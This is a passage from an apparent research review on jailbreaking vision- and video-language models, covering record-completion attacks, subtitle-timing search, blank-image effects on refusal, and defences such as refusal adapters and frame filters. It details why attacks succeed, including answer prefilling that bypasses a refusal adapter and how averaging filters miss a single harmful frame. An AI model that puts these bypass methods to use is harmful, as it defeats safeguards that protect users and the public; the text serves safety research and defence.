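The 32-billion-parameter model appears twice because the researchers first ran it with its weights compressed to 4 bits each. The compressed version looked much safer, but most of that advantage disappeared at full precision. A judge model scored the answers. Human reviewers separately checked 100 answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and found that 94% carried out the harmful query.

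The typed instruction accounts for much of the effect. With the same frames, a neutral instruction led to refusals in most cases, while the instruction to complete the record led to almost none. The attack also mostly worked without the frame describing the task, so the typed instruction alone was probably enough to make the job seem legitimate.

It is less clear whether the visual format matters. The researchers tried three text-only tasks from earlier work on coding agents, and the models filled in the requested data at most 36% of the time. But those tasks had different instructions and formats, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the query into a frame. A typed version of the same record would be a better control.

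### The gap between judging harm and refusing

Pan and colleagues then examined whether the models could tell that the queries were harmful. They used two measurements, both based on the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token. For the harm margin, *m*, they asked the model whether the request was harmful and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

*m* = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no).

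For the refusal margin, *r*, they gave the model the original task and compared the probabilities that its answer would begin like a refusal or like a compliant response:

*r* = log *P*(refusal opening) − log *P*(compliant opening).

A positive *m* means the model favours calling the request harmful, and a positive *r* means it favours refusing. The researchers measured both on a small matched set of 20 attacks and 10 "benign twins", which are harmless queries in the same kind of task. The table gives the median for attacks first, then for benign twins.

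| Model | Harm margin *m* | Refusal margin *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.06 / −5.19 | −8.44 / −10.97 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.69 / −2.75 | −8.00 / −9.82 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.25 / −2.75 | −3.02 / −4.35 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.75 / −4.12 | −2.33 / −6.65 |

In all four models, every attack had a higher harm margin than every benign twin, yet the median refusal margin stayed well below zero. Pan and colleagues call this the probe-decision gap. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a refusal margin of −8.44 means a compliant opening was about 4,600 times as likely as a refusal.

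The result is clearest for InternVL3.5-8B, which strongly favoured "yes" when asked about harm but still favoured compliance in the task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B ranked the attacks correctly, but its median harm margin was very close to zero, so it favoured neither answer when asked whether a typical attack was harmful. Its ranking was also less reliable on a broader test against 200 ordinary benign queries, where an attack had the higher harm margin 78% of the time.

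The refusal margins were also higher for attacks, so harm did influence the first token, but not enough to produce a refusal, possibly in part because the models connected harm with the query more readily than with the task. Of twelve yes-or-no questions, the one about the request separated attacks from benign twins by 5.0 points on average. None of the others, including those about what completing the task would involve, separated them by more than 1.5 points.

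In *Streaming Tax*, Yang, Chen and Wang (2026) found a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing, using ordinary harmful requests about videos rather than queries disguised as data. They compared models adapted for live video with the models they were built from. On 200 requests from *Video-SafetyBench*, one adapted model refused 35.0%, while its predecessor refused 74.5%. In four of the six pairs, 77% to 98% of the drop in refusals came from requests that the adapted model had labelled harmful when asked separately.

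Text models behave similarly when they have access to software tools. According to *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), they retain much of their information about harm but apply a different threshold for refusal. Much of that change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it.

### Training the first token

If the model already separates harmful queries from harmless ones, it might need little training to act on the difference. Pan and colleagues added an adapter, a small set of trainable weights 0.29% of the model's size. They trained it on 32 harmful queries, 32 ordinary harmless ones and 16 legitimate questions about security, medicine and law. The training pushed *r* towards at least 3 for harmful queries and at most −3 for the others. When *r* is 3, a refusal opening is about 20 times as likely as a compliant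 one.

Making every refusal more likely by a fixed amount would have worked less well. Some harmless queries in the training set had higher refusal margins than some harmful ones, so no fixed increase could separate the two groups. When the researchers tried a fixed increase on 60 attacks, 28 still produced harmful content, sometimes after the answer had begun like a refusal.

With the adapter, none of the five models gave a harmful answer to any of the 185 test queries. Each of the four smaller models refused at most 5 of 200 harmless queries, and the compressed 32-billion-parameter model refused 13. The harmless training examples were essential, because an adapter trained only on harmful queries led to refusals on 175 of the 200.

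The researchers also tested the prompt from *V-DEAL*, including its eight example refusals. The prompt reduced the ASR to between 0.5% and 11.9% on the four smaller models, but those models refused 4% to 32% of the harmless queries. This provides some of the missing evidence on over-refusal, though for record-completion tasks, not ordinary footage.

The adapter was less reliable outside the task Pan and colleagues trained it on. When they kept the layout but changed the stated purpose of the task, it refused only 3 of 15 harmful requests. Against FigStep, it reduced successful attacks from 157 to 27 of 185 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but made almost no difference on InternVL3.5-8B, where 51 attacks succeeded with the adapter and 50 without it. Training on several kinds of attack reduced the number of successful FigStep attacks to 3 or fewer on each model.

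Because the adapter mainly controls the first token, an attacker who can supply the start of the answer can bypass it. When the researchers tested this, 144 of 185 attacks succeeded. Against a version also trained to refuse after a supplied opening, no attacks succeeded in that setting and one succeeded in normal use.

### What a blank image does to refusal

If any image weakened refusal, there would be less reason to attribute the effect to the scene or task. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this by attaching a plain white image to typed requests that didn't mention an image. They ran 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding ones on 17 open models, some both with and without reasoning, for 22 settings in all.

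The blank image made 10 settings clearly stricter and 7 clearly looser, and had no clear effect in the other 5. To measure this, the researchers combined the share of harmful requests refused, *H*, with the share of harmless requests refused, *F*, in a refusal threshold:

*c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A lower *c* means the model refuses more. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the image raised *H* from 90.1% to 96.8% and *F* from 40.0% to 74.1%, which lowered *c* from −0.52 to −1.25. The researchers report this as a shift of +0.73, using positive values for stricter behaviour.

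The table includes models from two families that Chen and colleagues also tested, along with MiMo-VL. It lists refusal rates for text only first, then with the blank image.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Shift, blank image | Shift, one photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 96.9 / 98.5 | 50.3 / 77.6 | +0.52 | +0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 97.1 / 97.9 | 40.6 / 42.5 | +0.09 | +0.16 |
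| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning on | 76.8 / 77.4 | 3.5 / 6.2 | +0.15 | +0.23 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, reasoning off | 95.4 / 89.6 | 31.5 / 27.8 | −0.26 | −0.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 97.5 / 93.4 | 50.8 / 27.8 | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 93.9 / 69.6 | 43.6 / 20.2 | −0.85 | −0.50 |

An ordinary photograph usually had about the same effect as the blank image, and their effects correlated at 0.97 across all 22 settings. Neutral text of the same length did not reproduce the image's effect in 11 of the 15 settings that allowed a clear comparison. The effect therefore seems to depend mainly on whether an image is present. The researchers couldn't explain why adding an image made some models stricter and others looser.

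In most settings the image came after the request, so it couldn't have changed how the model processed the request. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used 100 harmless requests to examine the last step before the answer in Qwen3-VL-8B. They measured the average change that the blank image made to the model's activations at that step. Adding this change to text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from requests with an image lowered them from 81 to 64. An image can therefore alter the final decision without adding to the meaning of the request, much as the record-completion task lowers refusal without hiding the harmful query.

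### Reconciling blank images with scenes and tasks

The blank-image results don't contradict SceneJail, because the two experiments make different comparisons. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared typed requests with and without an image. In SceneJail, the request is always inside an image, even when the background is white, so the presence of an image can't explain why fitted scenes worked better than random ones.

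A blank image also has too small an effect to explain the other results. It changed Qwen3-VL-32B's refusal rate for typed harmful requests by less than one percentage point. When Chen and colleagues wrote requests on a white background, the same model gave harmful answers to 24.9% of them, and to 64.7% with random scenes. The requests and scoring differed between the studies, and the 64.7% includes retries, but putting the request into the picture seems to matter much more than attaching a picture to it.

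Unrelated backgrounds, such as photographs, everyday clips and random images, have given attackers little consistent benefit. The large gains came when the surrounding material made the request part of a task, such as completing a record or continuing a story. This fits Chen and colleagues' hypothesis, but the strongest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues' typed instruction rather than footage.

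Some evidence suggests that blank video also affects refusal. Yang, Chen and Wang compared adapted models with their predecessors on 240 harmful requests, with and without black frames. In one pair, the two models refused or safely redirected text-only requests at about the same rate, but the adapted model's rate was 55 points lower when both received black frames. In another, the adapted model's rate was slightly lower than its predecessor's on text alone but 45 points higher with black frames. The black frames must have changed the behaviour of at least one model in each of these pairs, but the published differences don't show which one or in what direction.

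Chen and colleagues report no tests of harmless requests in their scenes, so it isn't clear whether a fitted scene makes a model more willing to answer everything or only worse at recognising harm. In the blank-image study, whenever refusal changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, both rose or both fell. If scenes work the same way, a model that looks less safe in SceneJail might also refuse fewer legitimate questions, and training it to distrust such scenes could make it refuse more of them again.

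## Effects of video length, clip duration and clip position

In SceneJail, at least part of the request was on screen throughout a five-second video. A harmful segment in ordinary footage takes up only part of the video, so the model's response may also depend on the video's length, the segment's duration, position and share of the frames, and the variety of the footage. These factors tend to change together, so it is hard to tell which one caused a result.

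Suppose the two-minute cooking video contains a four-second harmful segment and the model samples one frame per second. The table shows how three changes affect the frames the model receives.

| Setup | Harmful frames | All frames | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 120 | 3.3% |
| Video twice as long | 4 | 240 | 1.7% |
| Segment twice as long | 8 | 120 | 6.7% |
| Frame rate twice as high | 8 | 240 | 3.3% |

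If refusal depends on the number of harmful frames, doubling the frame rate should affect it, but doubling the video's length should not. If it depends on the proportion of frames that are harmful, the reverse should be true. For models that take a fixed number of frames, a longer video also makes the harmful segment more likely to fall between two sampled frames.

### A request at the start, middle or end

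In *TempJail*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a controlled test of position. They placed a harmful request as a subtitle at the start, middle or end of a plain white five-second video, and displayed it for one to five seconds. They used 50 requests from HADES and tested Qwen3-VL-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba. The model received all 50 frames of each video, so frame sampling could not remove the text.

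Each cell gives the ASR followed by the refusal rate. At five seconds the request fills the whole video, so the three positions are the same.

| Time on screen | Start (%) | Middle (%) | End (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 38 / 63 | 46 / 54 | 48 / 52 |
| 2 seconds | 42 / 58 | 48 / 54 | 46 / 54 |
| 3 seconds | 44 / 58 | 42 / 52 | 44 / 55 |
| 4 seconds | 40 / 58 | 42 / 56 | 42 / 55 |
| 5 seconds | 42 / 61 | 42 / 61 | 42 / 61 |

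For the one-second request, ASR was 10 percentage points higher when the request was at the end of the video than at the start. With 50 requests, an ASR near 44% has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50), or about 7 points. The difference between two such independent estimates has a standard error of about 10 points, as large as the observed gap.

The same 50 requests appeared in every position, so a request-by-request comparison would be more sensitive. But a 10-point difference is only five requests. Even if moving the text to the end made five more requests succeed and none fail, the probability of all five changes going in the same direction by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. Any change in the opposite direction would weaken the evidence further.

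For every duration up to four seconds, the refusal rate was 2 to 11 points higher when the request was at the start. This is a little more suggestive, but the four durations reuse the same requests, and the subtitles overlap more at longer durations.

The test therefore provides no good evidence that position matters, though it is too small to rule out a moderate effect. A study that used separate requests for each position would need nearly 400 requests per position to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. The start and end positions in these videos were also only four seconds apart.

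Duration made little difference either. Averaged over the three positions, ASR was 44% for one second, 45% for two, 43% for three and 41% for four, compared with 42% for a request that stayed on screen throughout. A request in 10 of 50 frames worked about as well as one in all 50. The other frames were blank, so the model had no other visual content to attend to.

Pan and colleagues found a clearer effect of order in their record-completion attack, which has only three frames. With the frames and query unchanged, the attack succeeded every time when the record was last, in a large majority of cases when it was first, and noticeably less often when it was in the middle. But the other two frames explain the task and give a worked example, so moving the record also changes whether the model reads it before or after its instructions, which does not happen when a harmful clip moves within unrelated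 footage.

### Refusal rates that don't fit 50 requests

With 50 requests and one answer to each, every rate would be a multiple of 2%. All the ASRs are multiples of 2%, but the refusal rates include 63%, 61% and 55%. ASR and refusal rate also add up to 101% for the one-second request at the start and 105% in another condition of the same test, although a single answer would not normally count as both harmful help and a refusal.

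Zhou and colleagues probably calculated the attack success rate and the refusal rate from different totals. In their main experiments, they queried the model five times per request and counted the attack as successful if any of the five answers was harmful. If they did the same here but calculated refusal over all 250 answers, the refusal rate could be any multiple of 0.4%. A request that received one harmful answer and four refusals would then count as a success and also add to the refusal rate.

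They don't describe this procedure for the position test, and they set the model's temperature to zero, which should make repeated answers nearly identical. The explanation works only if answers still varied somewhat between calls, which is common with hosted models. Whatever the cause, the refusal rates can't be compared directly with the ASRs beside them. If one harmful answer in five was enough for success, the ASRs would also be somewhat higher than in a test with one answer per request.

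### Related and unrelated dialogue

The material before the request had a larger effect than the request's position. In a further set of videos, Zhou and colleagues preceded the request with a short dialogue of five questions and five answers, shown as successive subtitles. In one version the dialogue led up to the request, and in the other it was about scenery. The request always stayed on screen for one second.

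The table compares three videos in which the request fills the final second and only the first four seconds differ.

| First four seconds | ASR (%) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 48 | 52 |
| Unrelated dialogue | 34 | 64 |
| Related dialogue | 64 | 34 |

The gap between related and unrelated dialogue was 15 requests, or about three standard errors. Each dialogue differed from the blank version by only seven or eight requests, but related dialogue had a higher ASR than the bare request shown for the same total time in all ten combinations of position and duration. Unrelated dialogue had a lower ASR than the bare request in nine combinations and the same ASR in one. All ten combinations use the same 50 requests, so they are not independent tests.

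Unrelated dialogue is the nearest equivalent in this study to placing a harmful segment in benign footage. Refusal was more common with unrelated dialogue, the opposite of what we would expect if harmless material simply diluted the harm. A sudden change of subject may make the request stand out, though the experiment doesn't test this. The effect of related dialogue fits the earlier results on tasks and stories. The answers in that dialogue, which a language model wrote, may also have given the target model useful material for its own answer.

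The dialogue was effective even when shown very briefly. In the two-second version, all ten subtitles appeared within one second, for one frame each. ASR with related dialogue was between 54% and 64%, compared with 64% when each subtitle had about four frames.

### Searching for a better timing

Zhou and colleagues then kept the related dialogue on screen for the full five seconds but varied how long each subtitle appeared. On VLJailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, the ASR of Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 52% with equal timing to 68% with the best of three random schedules. On HADES, the best random schedule raised the ASR of Qwen3-VL-Plus from 86% to 90%. Both comparisons favour random timing because they use the best of three random schedules but only one equal schedule.

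The 86% is puzzling because the position test used the same model, request set, kind of dialogue and white background, but had an ASR of 64%. The request stayed on screen longer in that test, and the model may have sampled the videos at a different rate or answered a different number of times. Still, the 22-point difference between these similar setups is more than twice the largest gap between positions.

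The full attack searches for a separate schedule for each request. It tries up to 30 schedules in three batches of ten and stops once one works well enough. The table compares this search with equal timing, with results averaged over 50 requests from each of the two sets. The first two columns use generated background footage, and the last uses a white background.

| Model | Equal timing, ASR (%) | Searched timing, ASR (%) | Searched timing, white background, ASR (%) |
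|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 | 71 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81 | 92 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 86 | 98 | 92 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 85 | 97 | 93 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise from 11% to 71% on GPT-5 to timing alone. But the equal-timing version used one schedule, while the search could try 30, and they report no control with 30 attempts at a fixed timing. If each new schedule had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 30 would succeed about 71% of the time (1 − 0.96³⁰). Real attempts are not independent, but the rise could still have occurred without any schedule being much better than equal timing.

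Replaying an identical video 30 times would be a weak control if the model's answers barely changed. A better control would keep the timing fixed and make 30 other small changes, such as to the text colour. If that also raised ASR to about 70%, the number of attempts would be the important factor.

Results from the search also suggest that repeated attempts explain much of the gain. On Qwen3-VL-Plus, the first batch raised ASR from 60% to 92% on HADES and from 62% to 90% on VLJailbreakBench. After all three batches, ASR was 96% and 100%, respectively. The search draws its first batch at random, so most of the improvement came from having ten random schedules to choose from. The model's answers may well be sensitive to small changes in timing, but Zhou and colleagues do not identify a kind of schedule that works in general.

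Timing can also change what the model reads. In the main experiments, it received four frames per second, or 20 in all. With eleven subtitles, as in the position test, equal timing would give each one or two frames, and a subtitle shorter than a quarter of a second could fall between frames. At two frames per second, the model would receive only ten frames, so at least one of the eleven subtitles would be missing, but ASR on HADES was still 88%. The attack evidently doesn't need every subtitle, and some schedules may work because they drop or shorten the ones that would prompt a refusal.

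For the two Qwen models, adding the dialogue raised ASR more than searching for a timing did. On a white background, adding the dialogue at equal timing raised average ASR from 33.0% to 74.5%, and the timing search raised it further to 92.5%. Zhou and colleagues don't report the same breakdown for GPT-5, which gained by far the most from the search.

Pan and colleagues had much less success with an approximate version of the attack, which they built from the published description rather than the original code. On 185 requests, ASR ranged from 0% to 14.6% across five open models, and on four other sets of requests it never exceeded 30.5%. They call these figures lower bounds. They also tested different models, so their results don't refute the original ones, but they suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on implementation details.

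### More clips on a harmful subject

Kang and colleagues tested videos containing one to four two-second clips, each showing a different scene related to the harmful request. They ran 1,460 requests on eight open models, with each request either typed or written at the bottom of the picture. The table gives the average ASR across the eight models.

| Clips | Length | Typed request, ASR (%) | Request in the video, ASR (%) |
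|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 56.7 | 67.2 |
| 2 | 4 seconds | 59.7 | 69.3 |
| 3 | 6 seconds | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| 4 | 8 seconds | 64.6 | 70.3 |

When the request was typed, going from one clip to four raised ASR by 7.9 points on average. The three Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3.5-8B gained between 9 and 18 points, while the other four gained between 0.3 and 4. When the request was in the video, the average gain was 3.1 points. Without Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which gained 11.2 points, the average would have been about 2.

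With typed requests, average ASR increased most for the subjects that models otherwise refused relatively often. It rose from 43.2% to 63.2% for illegal activity and from 22.9% to 40.9% for hate speech. ASR for high-risk government decisions, another of the 13 categories, was low regardless of the number of clips.

Adding clips also makes a video longer and gives the model more frames. At four frames per second, one clip supplies 8 frames and four supply 32. But the number of frames doesn't seem to explain the higher ASR. When Kang and colleagues doubled the frame rate on four models, ASR with four clips changed by less than one point. Repeating a single clip to fill the extra time did not raise ASR either, so the variety of scenes is the most likely explanation.

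Adding a fifth clip had little effect, changing ASR by between −1.7 and +1.2 points across four models and both ways of presenting the request. In commercial models, the effect of adding clips was mixed. From one clip to five, ASR on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 34.3% to 41.3% with the request in the video, but only from 34.4% to 35.9% with a typed request. On GPT-5-mini, it rose from 23.2% to 24.9% with typed requests and fell from 26.2% to 23.3% with requests in the video.

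Kang and colleagues also examined the internal activations of four models. As the number of clips grew, the activations moved away from those of harmful videos that the models had refused and towards those of harmless videos. The researchers suggest that variety makes the harm harder to recognise. However, the harmless videos came with harmless questions, so the two groups differed in more than their footage. The shift might reflect a greater readiness to answer as much as weaker recognition of harm.

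Every clip in these videos relates to the harmful request, so the harmful share stays at 100% as the video gets longer. The results therefore concern variety within harmful footage, not dilution by benign footage. Adding three clips of someone chopping vegetables to one harmful clip might have the opposite effect, as unrelated dialogue did for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

### Why an average can lose a single harmful frame

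Dilution is easier to demonstrate in a filter that combines evidence from several frames. Pan and colleagues consider a video of *K* frames in which one frame has harm evidence *s*\* and each of the others has a lower value, *s*_b. The filter flags the video when the combined evidence exceeds a threshold τ that lies between the two values. If it averages the frames, the combined evidence is

(*s*\* + (*K* − 1)*s*_b) / *K*.

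The filter misses the harmful frame when this average is below τ. Multiplying both sides by *K* gives

*s*\* + (*K* − 1)*s*_b < *K*τ.

Subtracting *K**s*_b from both sides leaves *s*\* − *s*_b < *K*(τ − *s*_b). Since τ is greater than *s*_b, dividing by τ − *s*_b gives the limit:

*K* > (*s*\* − *s*_b) / (τ − *s*_b).

Suppose the harmful frame has evidence 1, the benign frames have 0 and the threshold is 0.2. The limit is then (1 − 0) / (0.2 − 0) = 5 frames. With four frames the average is 0.25 and the filter flags the video. With five it is exactly 0.2, and with six it is about 0.17, so the filter passes the video. A filter that takes the maximum instead of the average gets 1 for any number of frames, so it always flags the video.

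When several frames are harmful, the average with these values equals the harmful share of the frames, so the filter flags a video only if that share exceeds 20%. The four-second segment in the cooking video accounts for 4 of 120 frames, an average of about 0.03. The segment would have to last more than 24 seconds for the filter to flag the video. Sampling more densely would not help, because it adds harmful and benign frames in the same proportion.

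Using a threshold set on harmless inputs, Pan and colleagues detected a harmful frame almost every time when it was alone. When they added eight benign frames, a measurement of the whole video detected it less than half the time. Averaging the scores of separate frames never detected it, but taking the maximum of those scores still did.

On the record-completion attack, a filter that used the maximum caught 99% to 100% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary harmless ones. On a difficult set of 30 harmless queries about subjects such as security, medicine and law, it wrongly flagged up to 30%.

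The derivation doesn't predict whether a video-language model will refuse, because the model's attention mechanism can give one frame much more weight than the rest instead of simply averaging them. The largest version of Qwen3-VL could find a single inserted frame in a two-hour video almost every time, but that test told the model what to look for. When nothing in the question refers to a brief harmful segment, the segment may still have too little influence on the first words of the answer to cause a refusal.

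Cao and colleagues argue in their study of prompt-guided sampling that detection depends on the proportion of harmful frames, not their number. They counted the harmful frames that one selection method kept from a four-second clip in a video with about 136 candidate frames. When the method could keep 32 frames, an average of 1.69 were harmful, or 5.3% of those kept. With 64 it kept 2.86 harmful frames (4.5%), and with 128 it kept all 4 (3.1%). Because the number of harmful frames rose while their share fell, comparing detection rates across these settings would be a good test of the argument, but the study doesn't report how often the model detected the clip at each one.

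### Videos that last minutes or hours

Most evidence from longer videos concerns omission. Cao and colleagues lengthened the harmful clip from 4 to 36 seconds in benign videos of roughly one to two minutes. They also altered the clip's pixels slightly so that methods that select frames based on the user's question would pass over it. Omission fell as the clip grew longer, steeply for two of these methods and gradually for the third, which avoids choosing similar frames. With the third method, the models still missed 68% of the 36-second clips, even though these took up roughly 30% to 60% of the video.

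They point out that a model is less likely to sample a clip of fixed duration from a longer carrier video, but that an hour-long video also has room for a minute-long harmful clip, which a viewer would notice more easily. In their earlier study, Cao and colleagues calculated that if a model takes 32 frames from an hour of footage, a segment shorter than 3.6 minutes supplies at most two of them. Both studies placed clips at random positions, and neither reports results by position.

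Clip position affects how well some models understand ordinary videos. *Video-LevelGauge* (2025) inserts the same short test clip at different points in a long video and divides the model's score at each point by the model's baseline score, which separates the effect of position from general ability. Some models do better with clips near the beginning, some with clips near the end, and others are fairly stable. A model whose score varies with position might also recognise a harmful segment more reliably in some places than in others. But the test questions are harmless, so the scores don't show whether better recognition would lead to more refusals.

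*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), the study that ranked 23 models, is more relevant here because it measures how often models refuse when unsafe material appears in otherwise safe videos. Commercial models generally handled these videos better than open ones, and one model's refusal rate reached 92.0%. The study reports results by model, so they don't isolate the effects of position and length.

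No published test appears to place a harmful segment at different positions in footage lasting minutes or hours and record how often models refuse. The experiments that vary position or the number of clips and measure harmful answers use videos of at most ten seconds. An attack that works in five seconds of white background could fail in an hour of footage because the model never receives the request, refuses it, or answers about something else.

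A useful test would insert the same segment at several points in benign videos of different lengths and record which frames reached the model. It would then calculate the refusal rate and ASR for all videos, and separately for those in which the model received the segment. Inserting harmless segments would show whether the model was refusing because of the harmful content or because of the abrupt change in footage.

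## Whether models refuse less for video than for still images

Papers on video jailbreaks often state that models are less safe with video than with still images. Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that video input created new weaknesses, and *SafeVid* attributes the problem to safety training on static material that does not carry over to video. Four studies have since measured the difference. Their estimates range from slightly below zero, meaning that models were slightly safer with video, to about 30 percentage points, depending on the model, the attack and what the researchers counted as the image version.

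### What a fair comparison holds constant

A model might refuse a harmful request that comes with a photograph of a locked door, but answer it when it comes with a ten-second video of someone forcing the door open. The video shows more than the photograph, so the extra information could explain the change.

A fair comparison would keep the model, request, visual content, number of frames and typed prompt the same, and change only whether the frames go in as separate images or as one video. This is possible because many models accept several images at once. The comparison should measure the effect of any difference in how the model processes the two. Wang and colleagues note that some models have separate components for images and video, while others use the same one for both.

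| Study | Image version | Video version | Same content | Same number of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | one frame of the video | up to 64 frames | partly | no |
| Wang and colleagues | one image | the image four times | yes | no |
| Chen and colleagues | one image | the image five times | yes | no |
| Kang and colleagues | 8 to 32 separate frames | the same frames as a video | yes | yes |

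All four kept the model and the requests the same. The typed prompt is harder to keep the same, because a prompt that mentions "the video" doesn't suit a set of images.

The studies also mostly measured harmful answers rather than refusals. A lower ASR for images could therefore mean that models refused more often, answered more vaguely, or failed to read the request. Only Wang and colleagues measured refusals in this comparison, on two models.

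### One frame against several

Liu and colleagues report that the attack success rate (ASR) on *Video-SafetyBench* was on average 8.6 percentage points higher for video than for a still frame from the same video. They gave four large models between 1 and 64 frames per video, and the table shows two of the results. The 16-frame figures come from their main experiment.

| Model and query | 1 frame, ASR (%) | 16 frames, ASR (%) | 64 frames, ASR (%) |
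|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, neutral query | 66.9 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B, harmful query | 52.0 | 67.0 | 72.0 |

ASR was still rising between 16 and 64 frames, although the input was a video in both cases. If only the type of input mattered, ASR would have jumped once the model received more than one frame and then stayed level. The researchers describe the rise for Qwen2.5-VL-72B as nearly linear. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of adding frames, which varies with the number added.

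More frames also show more of the scene. A neutral query refers to the harmful part only through the footage, and a single frame may not show enough for the model to interpret the query. The model might then give an off-topic answer, which the judge model would score as harmless. ASR could therefore rise with extra frames even if the model were no more willing to help.

This explanation works less well for LLaVA-Video-72B, because a harmful query states the request in words. The model's 20-point rise is better evidence that extra visual input weakens refusal, though the model already answered half of these queries harmfully with one frame.

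The researchers could have compared each video with the generated picture they animated to make it, which would have been a closer image control.

Liu and colleagues also compare their benchmark with four sets of harmful requests that use still images. With neutral queries, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an ASR of 74.0% on *Video-SafetyBench*, compared with 66.9% on MM-SafetyBench, 40.8% on FigStep, 36.0% on JailBreakV and 11.6% on HADES. They take this as a sign that video makes safety harder, but their single-frame test suggests that differences between the requests in each set matter more. With one frame, the model's ASR on *Video-SafetyBench* was still 66.9%, so the extra frames account for only about 7 of the 33 points between *Video-SafetyBench* and FigStep.

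*Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* also includes FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, but only with their images converted to video. Its scores show how models handle the converted attacks, but not whether conversion made the attacks more effective.

### One image repeated as a video

A video made by repeating a single image has the same visual content as the image. Wang and colleagues took six existing image attacks, repeated each image four times to make a video, and tested both versions on the five models they used for SPTV, their own attack. The table gives the average ASR.

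| Attack | Still image, ASR (%) | Repeated as video, ASR (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request with a clean image | 4.5 | 4.6 | +0.1 |
| Generated picture of the subject | 7.7 | 7.3 | −0.4 |
| Written text | 12.5 | 13.3 | +0.8 |
| Generated picture with written text | 24.0 | 22.7 | −1.3 |
| Image with adversarial noise | 6.7 | 5.6 | −1.1 |
| FigStep | 25.9 | 28.6 | +2.7 |

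Three of the six attacks worked less well as video. The average attack success rate (ASR) across all six was 13.6% for images and 13.7% for video, so repetition made almost no difference overall. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, repetition mostly lowered ASR. The rate for the generated picture with text fell from 15.0% to 8.8%, and only FigStep's rate rose.

FigStep, which the paper uses to introduce the weakness of video, gained more from video than any other attack. Its ASR rose on all five models, by between 0.7 and 5.6 points. The largest rise, on GPT-4.1-nano, was nine of 160 requests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives firmer evidence, because its rise from 25.7% to 29.4% over 2,000 requests is about 2.6 standard errors, even without comparing the versions request by request. This small effect doesn't depend on one judge, since the gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B grew from 3.7 to 6.0 points when the researchers replaced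 Llama Guard 3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The effect varies by topic. On Qwen2-VL-7B, repeating the FigStep image raised the attack success rate (ASR) for 11 of the 16 topics, including a rise from 55.6% to 68.2% for illegal activity. But it lowered ASR from 33.0% to 23.5% for health advice and from 43.5% to 36.3% for violence.

The two attacks whose ASR rose most, FigStep and the one using only written text, both depend on the model reading text. The three whose ASR fell contain a generated picture or added noise. Showing several copies of the text may make it easier to read, which would raise ASR without making the model less inclined to refuse. A test with harmless written questions could check this.

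Wang and colleagues also conclude that video attacks withstand system prompts better than image attacks do. That was true of SPTV but not of a plain repeated image. FigStep's ASR was slightly higher as a still image than as a repeated one, at 8.1% versus 5.6% with the system prompt for images and 0.6% versus 0.0% with the one for video.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models, repeating each FigStep image over a five-second video at one frame per second. Each cell gives the ASR for the still image, then for the video.

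| Model | HADES (%) | SafeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.7 / 77.9 | 43.4 / 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 10.9 / 11.6 | 14.4 / 17.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.9 / 40.3 | 22.0 / 36.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 10.1 / 24.9 | 9.8 / 18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 77.2 / 82.4 | 53.6 / 55.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 74.8 / 82.0 | 52.0 / 57.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.9 / 18.4 | 28.6 / 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.0 / 12.9 | 19.4 / 18.6 |
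| Average | 35.7 / 43.8 | 30.4 / 35.5 |

On average, video raised ASR by 8.1 points on HADES and 5.1 on SafeBench. All six open models had a higher ASR with video on both sets. The gain was largest for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose ASR nearly doubled on HADES, and smallest for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

The commercial models show no such pattern. On SafeBench, video lowered the ASR for Gemini 3.5 Flash by 4.6 points and for GPT-4.1 by 0.8. Across both sets of requests, the two models' percentages correspond to 449 successful attacks out of 2,500 with still images and 448 with video. Google and OpenAI may have trained their models to treat writing in images and video alike, but the test can't show why the gap disappears.

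The size of the effect also depends on the setup. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Wang and colleagues found a gain of 3.7 points, while Chen and colleagues found gains of 14.1 and 13.0. Both teams used FigStep images and Llama Guard 3, but their requests differed, and Wang's team used four frames while Chen's used five.

In both studies the video version has more frames than the image version, so a difference in refusals could come from the video format or from repetition. Testing the model on four or five copies of the image, given as separate images, would have distinguished the two effects.

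### The same frames as images and as video

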